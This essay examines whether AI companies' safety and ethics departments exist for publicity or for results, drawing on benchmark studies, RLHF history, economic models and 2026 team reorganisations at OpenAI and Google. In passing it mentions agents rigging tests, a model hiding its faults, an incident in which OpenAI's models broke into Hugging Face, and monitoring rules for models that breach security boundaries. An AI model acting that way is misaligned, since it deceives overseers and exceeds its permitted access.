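Warning that a model is dangerous would be an odd way to advertise it. Such a warning attracts regulators, worries cautious customers and gives lawyers something to quote after an accident, and the company could demonstrate the model's abilities with less frightening tests. The charge that safety warnings are advertising is more plausible for vague talk about future systems than for a report on a particular flaw in a product already on sale.

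A related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Meyer and Rowan observed that powerful organisations try to get their own goals and procedures written into public rules, as carmakers do with the standards for an adequate car. If a law required the kind of risk assessment that a large AI company's safety department already produces, that company would have little extra work to do, while a start-up would have to hire a department.

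Large companies can afford to comply with almost any rule more easily than small ones can, including good rules, which weakens this charge. Stronger evidence would be a company supporting the rules it already met and opposing the ones that would make it change.

### Capability work with a safety label

A company could also fill its safety department with work it would have done anyway and call it safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easy this would be. It gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was a weighted sum of the model's results on a dozen general tests, from school mathematics to medical questions. After the tests were put on a common scale, a standard technique called principal component analysis set the weights so that the models' scores differed as much as possible. The capability score captured about 71% of the variation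 in the test results.

They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark (a standard test, scored here so that higher means safer), and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

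| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
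| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability. A company can raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model, then announce the gain as progress on safety. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a measure of safety. That part has a 76.8% correlation with capability, and the test's makers had included it only for comparison.

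But the lower half of the table weakens this case, because a company can't improve its scores on jailbreaks or dangerous knowledge just by building a more capable model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may rate worse than GPT-2 because GPT-2 couldn't produce a weapon design. To do well on such tests, a company needs researchers working specifically on safety.

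Ren and colleagues blame mislabelling only partly on public relations. They also blame the habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, and academics who present their proposals in ways that appeal to grantmakers. They don't measure how much each contributes. A model that avoids falsehoods is also worth having even if it does so only because it is more capable.

Research has since moved on to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that safety and capability are only partly correlated, and that safety training reduced vulnerability by much more than general progress would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks and notes early evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack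 or misbehave more on their own. It should be harder to relabel capability gains as safety progress when more capable models don't automatically look safer.

The measurements are still poor. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks that found recurring gaps between the behaviour they measured and the risks they were supposed to cover. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports on interviews with people who build such benchmarks. Some had hoped to hold AI companies accountable, but the interviewees often didn't know whether anyone used their work.

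### How a department for show can become real

Bietti thinks that critics of ethics washing often confuse ethics with the boards and programmes that companies set up in its name. They come to see moral philosophy as a communications strategy, a rival to political organising, or ivory-tower talk. Bietti defends it as a way to work out what companies and governments should do, including whether a company should regulate itself at all. This means that a company ethicist's argument deserves an answer on its merits, even if the company hired the ethicist for the publicity, though it doesn't show that any particular department is useful.

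Meyer and Rowan themselves suggest how a department can outgrow the reason it was created. People in a ceremonial structure keep up appearances, they write, but also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". New departments try to turn their practices into professional standards that schools and laws then enforce. Units with prestige outside an organisation also gain power inside it, so researchers hired for their fame might use that fame to get a say over products.

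Meyer and Rowan offer this as a theory and don't estimate how often it happens. OpenAI's Superalignment team is a discouraging case. Its leaders were among the most famous AI researchers, but by most accounts they still couldn't get the chips they needed.

### What the cynical account predicts

If a department exists mainly for show, its researchers should have the most freedom where their findings matter least to the business. The tobacco council funded basic cancer science. An AI company might similarly fund research on the risks of systems nobody has built yet, or the biases of a model it no longer sells. Researchers who study a product close to launch should meet more resistance, such as extra reviews of their papers, requests for a softer tone, or trouble getting data and computing power.

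If a department exists mainly for show, the company should also publicise it more than its effects warrant. Google, for instance, cited more than 75 papers on responsible AI in 2019 and more than 200 in 2020, but those counts don't show what it did with the research. Outsiders should also struggle to find launches the company delayed or revenue it gave up because of the department's findings.

How a department kept for show operates depends on whom it is meant to impress. A company that wants to attract scientists is likely to give them real freedom to publish, at least while good researchers are hard to hire. One that wants to influence regulators is likely to keep the department close to its lobbyists, and some people interpret Google's decision to move a safety team into global affairs this way. If companies are merely copying one another, their departments would probably look similar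 on paper but operate very differently in practice, and the companies would have little interest in finding out whether the departments work.

The pattern of restrictions on researchers is more revealing than publicity or a lack of documented sacrifices. Publicity proves little, and a company may keep quiet about a product it dropped. A company looking for answers would have the most reason to listen to its researchers about products it was about to sell, while a company with a department for show would least want to hear from them about those products.

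## The case that the departments exist to get results

A company might pay for safety research even if nobody outside ever heard about it. The charitable argument has four steps, like the cynical one:

1. A company has its own uses for research on safety and ethics.
2. It can't get all of that research from outside.
3. It gains nothing from the research unless its managers hear bad news and act on it.
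4. So a company that wants results will fund a department and give it some influence.

Defenders give three reasons why a company would want the research. Unsafe products lose customers and bring lawsuits, a company needs its own experts to use other people's science, and some founders and employees sincerely worry about what they are building. These reasons can favor different research. A company that cares only about sales has little use for a study of how AI might affect wages in ten years, while a worried founder might gladly fund one. None of the reasons requires the company to publish its findings, since managers are the ones who need to hear the bad news.

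### Unsafe products lose money

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a market in which one company sells access to an AI model and several competing businesses build on it. Nobody in this market cares about safety for its own sake, but the businesses pay for safety training because accidents cost them money. For example, if a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and a regulator may fine it. The AI company pays for safety training because businesses will accept higher fees for a safer model.

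Businesses that buy AI generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because each competes to have lower accident costs than its rivals. But the AI company may spend too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and so collects only part of what its safety work is worth to its customers. This is a problem for the argument that the departments exist to get results, since it is the AI company that has the research department.

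The commercial reason for safety research has probably become stronger now that companies sell agents. A customer who asks an agent to repair a program doesn't want it to rig the tests or leak personal data. Safety research into why models do such things also helps companies build the reliable agents that customers are paying for.

### Knowing enough to use other people's research

Commercial need explains why a company would fix its chatbot, but not why it would pay for research its rivals can read. Rosenberg asked the same question about basic research in general in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (1990, reprinted 2009). At the time, the American government paid for about two-thirds of the country's basic research, and the usual explanation was that society gains more from such research than the company doing it.

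Rosenberg gave several reasons why companies do basic research, according to AcaWiki's summary of the article. An established company can wait a long time for an investment to pay off. Some companies made basic discoveries by accident while working on an applied problem, and a few of those discoveries won Nobel Prizes. Taking part in a research community may also be the best way for a company to keep up with it. Rosenberg saw some role for signalling too, since basic research can show a buyer such as the government that a company is competent.

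In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and use it commercially. This ability depends largely on what the company already knows. They compare it to learning a programming language, which students did much more effectively if they already knew another one. On this view, a company may do basic research less for any particular finding than to understand other people's findings quickly, including those of competitors.

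Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea that companies do research partly to learn from outside knowledge, using data from more than 1,300 lines of business. If the idea is right, companies should do more research where that knowledge is harder to absorb. Basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because nobody has tailored it to a company's needs, and its relevance to an industry raised research spending more than the relevance of applied science did. In chemicals and electrical equipment, companies even spent more where discoveries leaked more easily to rivals. Cohen and Levinthal don't treat that last result as a direct test of their theory, but if companies did research only to own the results, one would expect them to spend less where discoveries leak.

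AI safety has at least one good example of companies adopting outside research. AI control, a set of methods for limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do, came from an outside group, Redwood Research, and AI companies took it up later. A company without safety researchers would have struggled to tell whether the methods were any good. Hiring one person to read all the papers would not be enough either. Cohen and Levinthal argue that this person's colleagues need some background of their own to understand what they are told.

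But when Rosenberg was explaining why large companies did research, they were already cutting back on it. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) reports that the research share of American corporate R&D fell from 28% in 1985 to under 20% in 2015. Companies came to rely more on universities and start-ups. An AI company could do the same, keeping a few well-read scientists and leaving most of the safety research to others.

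Outside researchers can't study an unreleased model unless the company gives them access. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* estimates that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's chief executive. The employee's main advantage is knowledge that is commercially relevant or otherwise sensitive, which a company is least likely to share. The need for knowledge is therefore a good reason to study unreleased models in-house, but a weaker reason to do in-house work that a university could do as well.

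It is weaker still for subjects far from the company's business. Cohen and Levinthal think companies are most likely to underinvest in these subjects, and may not even consider researching them. A company that sells chatbots will learn a lot about chatbots in the ordinary course of its work, but not much about labour markets.

### From safety research to product

The best-known example of safety research that became product technology is training on human feedback. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it produced more story prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's Alignment team tried to fix this.

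The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts while an algorithm adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the team called the finished model InstructGPT.

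Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should only use information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

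The improvement also took relatively little computing. RLHF on the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending on alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend, was then more cost-effective than spending on larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had.

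The team was frank about what hadn't worked. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that instruction it produced no fewer, and when told to be toxic it produced more. It followed harmful instructions in most cases. It also did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, a loss the team called an "alignment tax" and reduced by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. They wanted the tax to be low because companies might not adopt a technique that made their models less capable.

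The clearest gains were in things a paying customer would notice immediately. Bias may have been harder to train away, and the team did measure it and publish the disappointing result. Still, one would expect this pattern if safety research makes the most progress where it is profitable.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) spread through the industry. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it the tool most associated with rapid progress in post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned from web text. He expects people to see it as the bridge to the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. So a safety team's method also helped make models more capable, which a critic of the AI race may not see as a benefit.

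Developers now use human feedback alongside other training signals. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that companies using RLHF keep updating their preference data and reward models, and sometimes have an AI judge answers instead of a person. The RLHF stage in *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses no new human labels because an openly available reward model scores the answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers chose rewards that a program can check, partly to avoid the noise of a reward model. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), training on preferences improves a model's taste more than its correctness, and developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work. But Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* (July 2026) says that paid workers still choose between answers and attack models to find faults, while the training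 aims at values set out in a written constitution.

InstructGPT was certainly a result, but it is less clear how much difference the Alignment team made. Customers wanted a model that followed instructions, so OpenAI would probably have built one even without the team. The team may mainly have made it arrive sooner or work better.

### Spending until the last dollar

In 2026, safety funders and researchers debated an equilibrium model that takes this doubt further. In the model, an AI company spends on safety until one more dollar would bring it no more commercial benefit than a dollar spent on improving its AI's capabilities.

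A simple case of Tsoy's formula for accident costs shows how this works. Suppose a company that does *k* million dollars' worth of safety research a year loses 100/*k* million dollars to accidents. Its total bill, in millions, is

100/*k* + *k*,

which is lowest when *k* is 10. The tenth million saves the company about $1.1 million in accidents, but the eleventh would save only about $0.9 million, so the company stops at ten.

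If a charity does $4 million worth of the same research and gives it away, the company needs only another $6 million's worth, so it cuts its own spending to $6 million and the total stays at $10 million. The charity has in effect given the company $4 million, which the company can spend on building its next model faster. To raise the total, the charity would have to fund more than $10 million's worth, or pay for research that the company would never have bought. Similarly, the businesses in Tsoy's market do less safety training when the AI company does more, though the total never falls.

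By the same reasoning, a researcher who takes a job the company would have filled anyway makes a difference only to the extent that she is better or cares more than the person who would have had it.

In this model, the department produces results that the company uses, and the company would be worse off without the department. Yet an extra donor or researcher may change almost nothing, because the company had already decided how much safety it wanted.

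The arithmetic assumes that companies know what accidents will cost and what research will find, which they don't. Cohen and Levinthal had little confidence that companies invest the right amount in absorptive capacity, because its benefits are intangible and indirect. The example also treats one safety project as a substitute for another. Outside work can instead give a company an idea it hadn't considered funding, as AI control seems to have done.

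A company's expected losses can also change suddenly. If the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models led the company in the example to expect four times the losses, it would double its safety spending from 10 to 20. The 2026 model adds a feedback loop. A visible accident alarms companies, governments and the public, and they put more effort into safety. As accidents become rarer, people relax and the effort falls again. Research that prevents small accidents could then be partly self-defeating, because it also prevents the alarm that leads to funding for more research.

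If companies adjust safety spending in response to visible trouble, that trouble may be very different from the actual danger. A model that hid its faults well wouldn't prompt them to spend more, and after a large enough catastrophe it might be too late for more spending to help.

### Harms that customers don't pay for

The commercial reason covers only losses that reach the company. If a man uses an AI system to make sexual images of a woman without her consent, she suffers the harm, and she may never have been the company's customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a typical market failure, and adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, appear late or are hard to trace. Suppose accidents in the earlier example cost a total of 400/*k* million dollars, and the company pays a quarter of that. It will still spend $10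 million, although $20 million would be best overall.

Catastrophes are a harder case, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose an accident that would do a trillion dollars of damage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The expected damage is a billion dollars a year, but a company worth $100 billion would expect to lose at most $100 million of that, so even a perfectly calculating company would ignore nine-tenths of the expected damage. Tsoy leaves catastrophes out of the analysis. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competing AI companies have mostly put off dealing with catastrophic risks, and proposes making them buy insurance so that insurers would insist on minimum safeguards.

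But some companies do spend money on these risks. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists real-time filters meant to stop the model from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and a programme that pays people to report ways round its safeguards. Probably few customers asked for either. Some of this spending is due to new laws and the fear of becoming the company whose model helped a terrorist. But some of it may well come from people who think the danger is real.

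### Belief under pressure

Sincere beliefs fill the gap only if the company keeps acting on them under competition. In the numerical example, suppose a race with a rival is so close that each dollar spent on capability brings in $4. The company will then cut its safety spending from $10 million to $5 million, even though no one has changed their mind about safety. A founder who insists on spending $10 million must be willing to make less money.

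Investors may not accept a delay for the sake of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that many AI companies are start-ups with enormous losses. A start-up that fails to grow as promised may lose its backing. In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, the commentator mhdempsey argues that the bet on users, regulators and investors rewarding safety has already failed, and that about a year remains to build safety into the technology before stock-market listings and competition make that impossible. This seems too strong about regulators, since California and the European Union now require some of the work. It is more convincing about investors, because a listed company has many more shareholders to persuade that a delay was worth it.

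Companies sometimes turn down money. A commenter on *Why AI safety should be for profit* praises Anthropic for keeping its safeguards when the US Secretary of War demanded their removal, with a $200 million contract at stake. Such a refusal is far better evidence of belief than a statement of principles. But the commenter also argues that a company can make trustworthiness part of its commercial strategy. If so, a shrewd company with no convictions might also have refused.

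Beliefs also belong to particular people, who can leave, as Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and its Superalignment team.

### Why researchers take the jobs

Many researchers who join these departments say that it is the shortest route to influence. An outsider has to hope that someone at the company reads her paper, believes it and has time to act on it. Inside, she can test her idea on the newest model, and it is part of her manager's job to persuade the people who build the next one. Some add that if they turned the job down, it would go to somebody who cared less. (The pay and prestige are excellent too, and researchers have pointed out that their colleagues mention this less often.)

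Staff can have power, as when their support helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI after the board fired him. But they used it to restore a chief executive, and the safety researchers who resigned the next spring did not have similar success. Employees may find it much easier to change their own team's plans than the company's.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post that advises against joining, says one more researcher is unlikely to substantially improve the odds of a good outcome, even if she resists the company's incentives. She might also have to sign an agreement that would stop her from taking an important safety insight elsewhere. Other critics think her presence does harm, because safety teams improve a company's reputation for safety more than its actual safety, and so weaken the case for restricting what it builds.

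Some safety researchers reply that a company could win goodwill for much less money. Research on how an AI might escape human control strikes most people as strange, and a charity donation would impress them more. This is a fair point about the general public, but it is less persuasive about the machine-learning experts who take the danger seriously, because these companies want to hire them. How much of a researcher's work the company uses determines whether her reputation does more for the company than her work does for safety, and she may not find out how much it uses until she has been there for some time.

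### What to look for

A company that wants results should put many of its researchers close to its products, where mistakes hurt it most. It should give them new models early, and its managers should press them for findings before a launch. The cynical account predicts nearly the opposite.

A company that wants results may still have good reason to hide a useful training method from its rivals, or a way around its safeguards from everyone. But a company protecting its methods will withhold flattering findings as well as unflattering ones, so withholding only the unflattering ones suggests that it is protecting its image. A company that wants to learn from outsiders should also let its researchers publish some of their work, because they need to take part in the research community to keep up with it.

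If the departments exist to get results, outsiders should be able to trace at least some safeguards back to research, as they can trace the training of commercial models back to experiments with human feedback. They should also find cases in which the company accepted a loss because of bad findings. If a company accepts a delay that costs more than any lawsuit or lost customer would have, its leaders probably believe in the research.

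## Whether the department has power inside the company

A safety department can delay a launch only if the people who want to launch have to listen to it. The political scientist Robert Dahl described power in 1957 as the ability to get someone to do what they otherwise wouldn't. By that standard, a safety team has power over a product team if it can make the product team change its plans. Outsiders can sometimes see this power in a company's rules even when they can't see the team's actual influence.

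To explain where such power comes from, Biddle and colleagues used *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, in which Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) argued that a department has power when other departments depend on it. They focused on how a company divides up its work and paid little attention to personalities.

### What makes other teams depend on a department

The engineers who run an AI company's computing clusters, for example, deal with chips that fail unpredictably in the middle of training. Few other people in the company could do their job, and if they all stayed at home on Monday, training might stop by that evening. In the theory's terms, the team copes with uncertainty, is hard to replace and is central to the company's work. A department needs some of each to have power, and the more it has of them, the more powerful it is.

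Safety and ethics departments face a lot of uncertainty, since nobody knows in advance how people will use a new model or how regulators will react to it. For Biddle and colleagues, an ethics office copes with uncertainty when it influences what the company builds and releases. Researchers who write a careful paper on how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers haven't coped with uncertainty in this sense if the chatbot's designers ignore the paper.

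A department is hard to replace if its skills are rare. A good company ethicist has to recognise a moral problem, trace it to a technical decision and work well with engineers who are short of time, and few people can do all three. But a department can lose this advantage by succeeding. Once product engineers can train models on human feedback themselves, for example, they no longer need the safety researchers who showed them how.

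A department's centrality depends partly on how many other teams' work is connected with its own. An ethics office could gain these connections by acting as a watchdog, placing its staff in product teams or running compulsory training. Centrality also depends on how quickly the company's main work would suffer if the department stopped, which puts safety teams at a disadvantage. If everyone who tests for biological-weapons risk left, the company could keep releasing models on schedule for years, perhaps until one of them helped somebody make a weapon. A release gate changes this, because if no model can be released without a signed evaluation, losing the evaluators would delay the next launch.

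### Pressure from outside

A company has little reason to make an ethics department central unless somebody penalises bad behaviour. Biddle and colleagues think customers, campaigners, governments, or people the company can't do without, such as major investors and workers who are hard to replace, could do this.

All of these pressures are hard to keep up. Customers rarely know what goes on inside an AI company, and campaigners run short of money. Regulators can get more information, but the politicians above them may depend on technology companies for campaign funds. Even well-meaning company leaders may cut corners when their own money or reputation is at stake.

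Government pressure has become more specific. The framework OpenAI wrote in response to new laws covers released models and some that only staff use. But a law on catastrophic risk protects only the people who assess such risks, not colleagues who study bias or AI's effects on jobs.

### Powerful offices that still fall short

An office can have power even when its company doesn't live up to what it advertises. Biddle and colleagues describe an under-resourced office, which has authority but too few people to use it everywhere. It might approve or reject early research projects but never see the finished products. A selectively committed office enforces its rules only when they are convenient. A co-opted office uses its power partly to protect wrongdoing. Their example is an office that makes sure research subjects give informed consent but covers up misconduct that would seriously harm the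 company.

An under-resourced office is hard to recognise from its output. Microsoft's nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI in a year come to about ten per working day, which could be manageable or far too many, depending on the size of the staff and the difficulty of the cases. A co-opted office is probably even harder to recognise, because much of its work is real and it can point to that work if questioned.

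### Is power the right test?

Biddle and colleagues claim that an ethics office is more than symbolic if and only if it has power. If power means only the ability to change what others do, this is almost true by definition, since a symbolic office is one that changes nothing. The claim is more interesting and more doubtful if having power means meeting the conditions set by Hickson and colleagues.

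Suppose an ethics office only puts up posters about fairness, and a few engineers check their data after reading them. Biddle and colleagues grant that this could happen but would still call the office performative. That seems to conflict with their own definition, because the posters did change what the engineers did. They could reply that the effect is fragile, since an engineer who changed her mind because of a poster may change it back when a deadline comes.

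A department can also be easy to replace and still have power. Suppose a company's board requires a safety review before every release, and any of five consultancies could do it. Product teams would have to satisfy whichever one had the job. But the company could switch to the most lenient one, so being replaceable would eventually weaken the reviewers.

Power also doesn't guarantee that a department does anything for ethics. A compliance office might deal with unpredictable regulators, employ the only people who understand the forms and hold up any launch with a form missing. It would be very powerful, but it might use that power only to collect forms. Biddle and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining an ethics office as one that works with other units to promote ethical values. But an outsider would still have to check whether a particular office does that.

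Biddle and colleagues also set a very low threshold. They say that an office has power if it meets each condition to any degree above zero, and many real departments would pass. The theory seems more useful for comparing two departments, or asking whether one department gained or lost power when the company reorganised.

### Google's council of 2019

Google's external advisory council would have done badly on every condition. Volunteers meeting four times a year would have struggled to cope with the uncertainties of products that changed between meetings, especially as Google's developers didn't have to take their advice. Google could also have replaced them with other advisers. Biddle and colleagues argue that even if the council had operated for longer, closing it wouldn't have significantly disrupted Google's research and development.

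Some of the objections that ended the council came from Google employees, who had power the council lacked because Google needed them to do its work. Together with outside critics, they got the company to reverse a public decision in nine days, less than the time between the council's planned quarterly meetings.

The council might still have gained some informal power if it had lasted longer than nine days. A well-known member who resigned in protest would have embarrassed Google, and the company might have changed a product to avoid that.

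### What closing a team shows

If a company can close a department, end its work and carry on as before, by this theory the department had little power. Companies usually say that the work continues elsewhere, so applying the theory means checking whether the work stopped and, if it didn't, where it went and who took over whatever authority the department had.

Closures are also a little hard for the cynical account to explain. A company that keeps a department to appear committed should be reluctant to close it, since closing it makes headlines. If the company does so anyway, it may have stopped caring what the people it wanted to impress think, or it may expect the savings or the new arrangement to be worth the bad press.

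Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left only about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. The team helped product designers apply Microsoft's rules on responsible AI. The Office of Responsible AI, which wrote those rules, survived, and Microsoft said it had been adding people to that office and to its product teams. Platformer also reported that an executive had told the team about strong pressure from the company's leaders to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft therefore lost some of the people who helped designers apply its rules when the designers had less time to work them out for themselves.

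Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported that most of its members were going to the generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure, and Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI across the company. Business Insider had earlier reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before the company would adopt its proposals. Those who moved to the product group would be closer to the decisions, but they would also work for managers who had a product to launch.

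### OpenAI's changes in 2026

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024 and disbanded another safety group, the mission alignment team, in February 2026. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reported that the team was formed around September 2024 and that its six or seven members moved to other roles across the company. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and then resigned in July, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*. The members can't do much as a group now that they work in separate jobs. No launch is known to have required the team's approval, and any authority it had probably came from Achiam's own standing.

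When OpenAI merged safety and research in July, the safety teams kept their work but got a new boss. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and his interim successor, Saachi Jain, would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, according to WIRED. If researchers and safety staff disagree about whether a model is ready, Glaese can now settle the matter herself. She was already OpenAI's head of alignment, so she knows the safety teams' subject. But in the memo announcing the change, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly". An executive responsible for both research and safety will find it hard to slow down.

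The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July is partly about wording, since both sides agree that senior specialists are responsible for separate risks. Constantin notes that nobody appears to have lost a job. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed to work on AI that can improve itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos de su* (2026).

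Whether the specialists still form a team matters most for risks that combine their subjects. Suppose a model is fairly good at hacking and fairly good at improving itself. The specialist in each subject might not raise an alarm, even though the two abilities together could be more dangerous than either alone. Constantin wrote in the original article that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. By OpenAI's account, Jain should have one, because all the specialists report to her.

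The Preparedness team didn't have the final say on launches even before July. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had consolidated its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations the company's leaders can reject. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a scorecard from an organization that campaigns on AI risk, urges OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override the advisory group. That change would probably give safety staff more power than keeping any particular team together.

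On 7 August, about a week after the reported disbanding, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met stricter security standards, and the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

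OpenAI also introduced an emergency rule. If its monitoring system detects that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The rule gives these teams power in Dahl's sense.

These measures fit OpenAI's account better than they fit a company that had lost interest in catastrophic risk. They also suggest that safety concerns can still be heard when one executive runs both research and safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quoted Glaese defending the new "requirements and expectations for safe development", even though they were slowing down research she was also responsible for. But the measures came only a month after the break-in at Hugging Face.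 The evidence would be stronger if safety staff could still stop a training run after a year without a serious incident.

### Google's transfers

Google had moved a responsibility team into its global affairs division once before, in 2022. The Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles, joined the division's compliance unit. Google said this would bring "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". Some members feared that they would protect Google more than its customers, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

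BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* reported that the team went on to conduct more than 500 reviews in a year. Then its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly, and Google restructured the team, giving assurances that the work would continue in a stronger form. A responsibility team can evidently keep working inside the division that handles lobbying, at least for a while. But the number of reviews doesn't show whether the reviewers became more lenient, as some members had feared.

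The team of about 90 that Google transferred in 2026 was to take its work with it, including research on chatbots' psychological effects on users. Google said that bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over models and products, according to Darth Sahara. But some staff told managers that they would see less of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and the company refused.

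Those refusals are hard to interpret. They suggest that Google wanted to keep the team together, which is inconsistent with trying to dissolve it. The requests suggest that some specialists expected to be less useful in global affairs, though they may have just preferred to work at a famous laboratory.

Before the transfer, the team's head, Helen King, had a formal role in DeepMind's decisions. She and the laboratory's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, chaired a council that evaluates its research, projects and collaborations, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. If King keeps that seat, she can object to a project without working for the people who are building it, and the team may be more independent than before. If she loses it, the team will depend on Google's assurances about access, computing power and headcount, which it needs to do its work but which don't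 give it the right to stop anything.

Within two months, OpenAI moved safety closer to research and Google announced that it was moving a safety team further away from research. Each company presented its change as good for safety.

### Embedded or dissolved

When a company spreads a safety team among its product teams, safety work may become part of every product or disappear. Defenders of the practice point out that an embedded researcher sees a design early, when she can perhaps fix a fault in an afternoon. A central reviewer may not see it until a week before launch, when the same fix would take a month. In Hickson and colleagues' terms, embedding should give safety work more power because it connects that work with more of the company's other work.

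Critics reply that an embedded researcher works for the product manager, who assigns her work and decides whether she is promoted. If a central team of 20 objects to a model, its head can take the argument to the chief executive, but if one embedded researcher objects, her manager can give the task to somebody else. Embedding should therefore reduce her power by making her easier to replace.

Both sides could be right about different findings. An embedded researcher is probably better placed to fix faults that her manager is glad to hear about, while a central team is probably better at raising objections that would delay the launch. So a company that embeds all its safety staff could have safer products in most respects but be more likely to miss a disastrous fault.

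Departures of safety and ethics leaders are weak evidence that a company has dissolved their work, especially when executives from other departments are leaving too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. Heidecke and Achiam had left shortly before. But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) also lists among the departures a former chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer, who was leaving after less than a year.

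Comparing the same work before and after a reorganisation would be more useful. If the company really embedded its safety staff, they should still spend most of their time on safety a year later, and their tests should start as early and be as thorough as before. If it dissolved the team, its former members will probably have drifted into ordinary product work, and the company won't have replaced those who left.

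If the old team had the right to delay a release or take a dispute to the board, it also matters whether anyone inherited that right. A company that wanted to preserve the work would have reason to name that person and tell the product teams. The best evidence that the right survived would be an embedded researcher who delayed her own team's launch and still got a good performance review.

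## Whether researchers may find and publish bad news

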